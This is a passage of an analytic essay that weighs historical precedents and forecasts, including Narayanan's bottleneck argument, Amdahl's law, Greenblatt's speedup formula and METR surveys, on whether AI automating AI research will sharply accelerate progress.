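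An optimist can reply that the old rate reflects how long it takes to train people, whereas a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has chips to run it. This is a good answer for labour, but chips then become the scarce input, and new chip factories take years to build. The forecasters of 1967 were wrong to treat the supply of programmers as fixed, and treating experiment compute as fixed may be the same mistake if researchers can learn to manage with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data do not show whether they can. The argument is therefore a reason not to call any particular limit permanent, but it cannot be used to predict when a limit will end.

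### The argument that tools only move the bottleneck

The sceptical argument also has three premises:

1. Each earlier tool speeded up one part of the work.
2. The other parts then set the pace, and the whole job never accelerated sharply.
3. AI is another tool of this kind.

In September 2026 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applied this argument to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He recalled that a year earlier many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan thinks we should expect the same by default as AI takes over research tasks, though he concedes that the precedent doesn't guarantee it.

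Narayanan (2026) explains the mechanism in a keynote from two months earlier, *What will be left for us to work on?*. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering it, which includes testing, integration and taking responsibility for the result. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the work, so by Amdahl's law a perfect coding tool would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing.

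The keynote's historical figures are less reliable. According to Narayanan, each wave of tools since machine code raised productivity almost tenfold, while employment grew roughly 10,000-fold. Few of the productivity figures for individual tools come near tenfold, and most of the ones that do are impressions. The employment figure also depends on starting from the tiny workforce of the earliest years, since the number of American programmers and developers has grown only about fifteenfold since 1970. In any case, rising employment shows that people wanted more software, but not that progress was gradual.

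The main objection is to premise 3. Earlier tools left people the work that the tools could not do, and none did much to improve its successor. A programmer can use one compiler to build a better one, but still has to design it. If an AI system could choose experiments, run them and interpret the results, the research would not have to wait for people at a later stage, and better versions of the system would do this work better.

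Narayanan replies that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but people remain a bottleneck because the work between tasks is essential and hard to formalise. Narayanan also argues that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. At one end, a language model suggests changes to a training method and a program keeps those that work, which is little more than an automatic search over settings. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. Narayanan expects the next few years to bring gains in things a computer can measure, such as speed and efficiency.

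Narayanan also worries that more productive researchers may not mean faster progress. By most measures, science as a whole has been slowing down while individual scientists have become more productive. AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled came out after both statements. It is hard to reconcile with the view that faster coding barely affects the pace of research. But a doubling falls short of an explosion, and METR measured mostly tasks with checkable answers, where Narayanan expected gains.

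Cotra expects the opposite by default, that researchers will speed up more and more as AI improves. The two views differ on how much work people will have left, which can be checked. If AI has already made Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast, as Cotra estimates, then by Amdahl's law the tasks it cannot speed up took at most a tenth of their time before AI. Records of how researchers spent their time before AI and what they do now would help show whether that is plausible.

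### AI as normal technology

The sceptical argument is part of a larger theory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative but still "normal". They offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

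The theory separates four stages: AI models improve, people build products with them, early users adopt those products, and people reorganise work around them. The last stage takes decades. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced only the steam engine and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, which allowed them to rearrange the whole factory.

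Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is about AI's effect on the economy, so it applies less to progress inside an AI company. Anthropic can start using a new model in its own research long before a hospital or a bank has reorganised around it. AI research could speed up sharply while the rest of the economy adapts as slowly as they expect.

Narayanan has also made the prediction more cautious. In earlier remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would not be an exception to the usual patterns. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the theory holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example of what might cause one. The concession is real but partial, because Narayanan still argues that self-improvement in a laboratory would not suddenly put everyone out of work, since the obstacles lie outside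 the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs 10 to 15 years of trials. That is a good reason to doubt that AI would quickly cure cancer, but drug trials do not slow down AI research.

### Essential difficulty in AI research

Brooks called the difficulty of expressing a design "accidental". If AI removes only that difficulty, the sceptical argument applies almost unchanged. The argument is much weaker if AI can also produce the design.

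Some impressive examples are less relevant than they look. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one case, when an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tried one setting at a time and found the cause, an obscure debugging flag, in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A badly chosen flag is a problem with the machinery, so the difficulty was accidental in Brooks's sense.

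The agents that studied how weaker models can supervise stronger ones are better evidence because they designed their own experiments, although they did not choose the question or the scoring method.

AI can also avoid the essential work by reusing a design. Claude's C compiler drew on decades of published knowledge about compilers, and Brooks agreed that reuse saves design as well as coding. Unlike the buyer of a software package, someone who asks AI for a program does not have to accept another customer's specification. AI also makes it easy to produce trial versions, which helps customers who don't know what they want until they have used something. They still need time to try each version and decide what they want.

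Unclear requirements are less of a problem in AI research than in most software. A researcher who wants to reach the same benchmark score with less computing power has an exact target, and the hard part is deciding which idea to try. If AI can try hundreds of ideas, it doesn't need to be as good at picking them. This replaces some of the essential difficulty with a need for computing power to run experiments, so the bottleneck shifts again, this time to compute. Other goals have no exact target. For example, nobody can write a complete test of whether a model will behave well in situations its developers did not foresee.

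### Research judgement as a lasting human stage

Anthropic calls research taste a human advantage "for now". In another argument from past limits, it suggests that AI may fail at this for a time and then become good at it, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Newer Claude models chose better next steps in research sessions that had gone wrong, but rarely improved on a researcher's good decision.

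Narayanan expects slower progress because nobody has a clear test of creativity, which makes it hard to train. Narayanan's team has been trying to measure it by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have already solved in an unreleased paper. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the researchers have thought about the problem for months, so they can judge the result. The agents have shown limitations in creativity and judgement, but Narayanan says AI might overcome these in the near future and does not base the argument on them.

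Progress can speed up even if humans still make the judgements. Anthropic argues that people who spend most of their time setting directions, which used to be a single-digit percentage of the work, can each steer far more research than before. The table uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate roughly the most that AI could speed up progress, depending on the share of research time that judgement took before AI. It assumes that AI does everything except judgement instantly and that computing power grows as it did before.

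| Share of research time spent on judgement | Maximum researcher uplift | Maximum overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 8.7 |

With a 5 per cent share, for instance, the uplift cannot exceed 20. Algorithmic progress is then at most 5.2 times as fast (20^0.55), and overall progress is at most 3.8 times as fast (2/3 × 5.2 + 1/3).

So a permanent human stage could allow anything from a modest gain to a very large one, and the stage's size matters much more than whether it exists. The formula's weights are guesses, and the share may not stay constant. For example, if AI produces twenty times as many results, people may need more time to choose between them.

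### The argument that the record is a poor guide

A third argument is that we can't learn much about AI from either the failed predictions of a ceiling or the disappointing tools, because there are few cases, people remember the dramatic ones, and many of the forecasters had something to sell.

The small number of cases matters even if we take them at face value. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened in *n* trials:

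chance next time = 1 / (n + 2)

If high-level languages, structured programming, fourth-generation languages, CASE tools and object-oriented programming count as five trials, none of which brought a sharp acceleration, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next tool a one in seven chance (14 per cent) of bringing one. Ten such trials would lower the chance to 8 per cent, which is still too high to dismiss.

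The rule also assumes that each tool was a separate trial. If all five fell short because they left the design to people, they are closer to one trial than five, and counting them as one raises the chance to one in three. These numbers depend heavily on how the trials are counted and aren't a serious forecast for AI.

One objection is that current evidence has the same defects. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses METR's heavily redacted findings alongside Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic gains if investors believe its research is accelerating. But its safety thresholds for automated research also give it a reason to play the acceleration down, and METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers therefore cannot correct for Anthropic's interests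 simply by lowering the numbers it reports.

I think it is better to rely on the parts of the record that do not depend on anyone's motives. A vendor's interests do not affect whether a five-million-line program runs or how many programmers a census counted. Using only these facts leaves less history to work with, but the evidence is more reliable.

### Choosing comparison cases

People can also reach almost any conclusion by choosing the right comparison. Narayanan mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years. The number of radiologists has since grown. Someone expecting acceleration could answer with Fermat's Last Theorem, where AI took 11 days to do work that a mathematician had a five-year grant for.

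A fairer method is to decide which features matter before looking at how each case turned out. The two that matter most here are whether the tool could do the whole job and whether it helped build a better version of itself.

| Case | Did the whole job? | Helped improve its successor? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | No | A little | Gradual gains and more programmers |
| Computers used in chip design | No | Yes, with engineers | Decades of fairly steady growth |
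| Electric power in factories | No | Hardly | Large gains after about 40 years |
| AI-written formal proofs | Nearly | Not directly | Years of work done in days |
| Fully automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

No past case combines the feedback with full automation. Chip design, the closest precedent for the feedback, produced exponential growth at a roughly steady rate for decades, with people doing much of the work. The proofs are the closest precedent for full automation, and they produced an enormous speedup on a job with an exact specification. Neither precedent rules out an explosion in AI research or, on its own, makes one likely.

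### How to judge a forecaster

Most forecasts about automated research are too recent to grade, so we have to judge them partly by their methods. A good track record can also mislead, because someone who only bets against rash predictions will nearly always win. We can tell more from whether a forecaster gave a number and a date, understood what was causing the trend, and learned from earlier mistakes.

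Extrapolating a curve without looking at its causes can produce bad forecasts. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. The worldwide gain was nearer 0.3 years, and much of it came from preventing early deaths, a source of gains that cannot keep accelerating in the same way. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also involve progress that speeds up further progress. Modelers such as Cunningham and colleagues improve on Kurzweil's approach by stating how the feedback works and which measurement would show that it is too weak.

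### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on unrelated questions, about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much to get the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

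This is a demanding test. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in all, and the forecasters were estimating the chance of the same increase in two years. Doubling the old pace would give only a ten-thousandfold increase over two years, so METR's later finding at Anthropic would fall well short even if it applied to the whole field.

The experts gave the event a median chance of 20 per cent and the superforecasters 8 per cent. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, they gave 20.5 and 18 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate more than doubled, so they seem not to have expected AI to have this ability soon. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many already expected it by 2027.

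The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. They considered extreme events such as global energy use halving or doubling in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention, much as Narayanan does.

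Eighteen people are too few to represent anyone else, and METR warned that some averages were fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecast about acceleration also cannot be proved wrong before 2029.

### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

Ryan Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 is easier to check. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI progress to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year. METR estimated about 2 times, though 1.3 would not have surprised its team. If METR's estimate is right, the gain was about 100 per cent, at least three times the 15 to 30 per cent Greenblatt expected.

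Under Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 1.4 to 2, a range that includes Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 for Mythos Preview. Doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of 5.3. If the pace did double, the forecast was wrong either because AI was helping researchers much more than Greenblatt thought or because the formula gives their work too little weight. But the benchmarks may exaggerate the acceleration, and if it was actually only 1.3, the forecast was right.

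METR's team was surprised too, although Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier.

Greenblatt's earlier forecasts were not consistently too cautious. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, but concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. By April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt was revising in the other direction. Having expected 2026 to be a bit slow, Greenblatt raised the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30 per cent. Publishing such revisions with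 reasons is good practice, but the revisions also show that the estimates are unsettled.

The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts in both directions. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than it had been that April, mainly because it had improved its model of AI R&D and less because of new evidence. A few months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. This median is for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If a change in a model can move a forecast by years, the exact date deserves little weight.

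Past accuracy doesn't show which group of forecasters to trust. In a survey of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The survey mostly tested forecasts of benchmarks and near-term effects, and two people can agree on those while disagreeing about whether research will accelerate.

Two forecasts are for early 2027. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, up from twice as valuable a year earlier, but this will be hard to check without better measurements. Anthropic made a much bolder forecast in March 2025, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. METR found in October 2026 that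 AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training, so for AI research, at least, Anthropic's forecast has only a few months left to come true.
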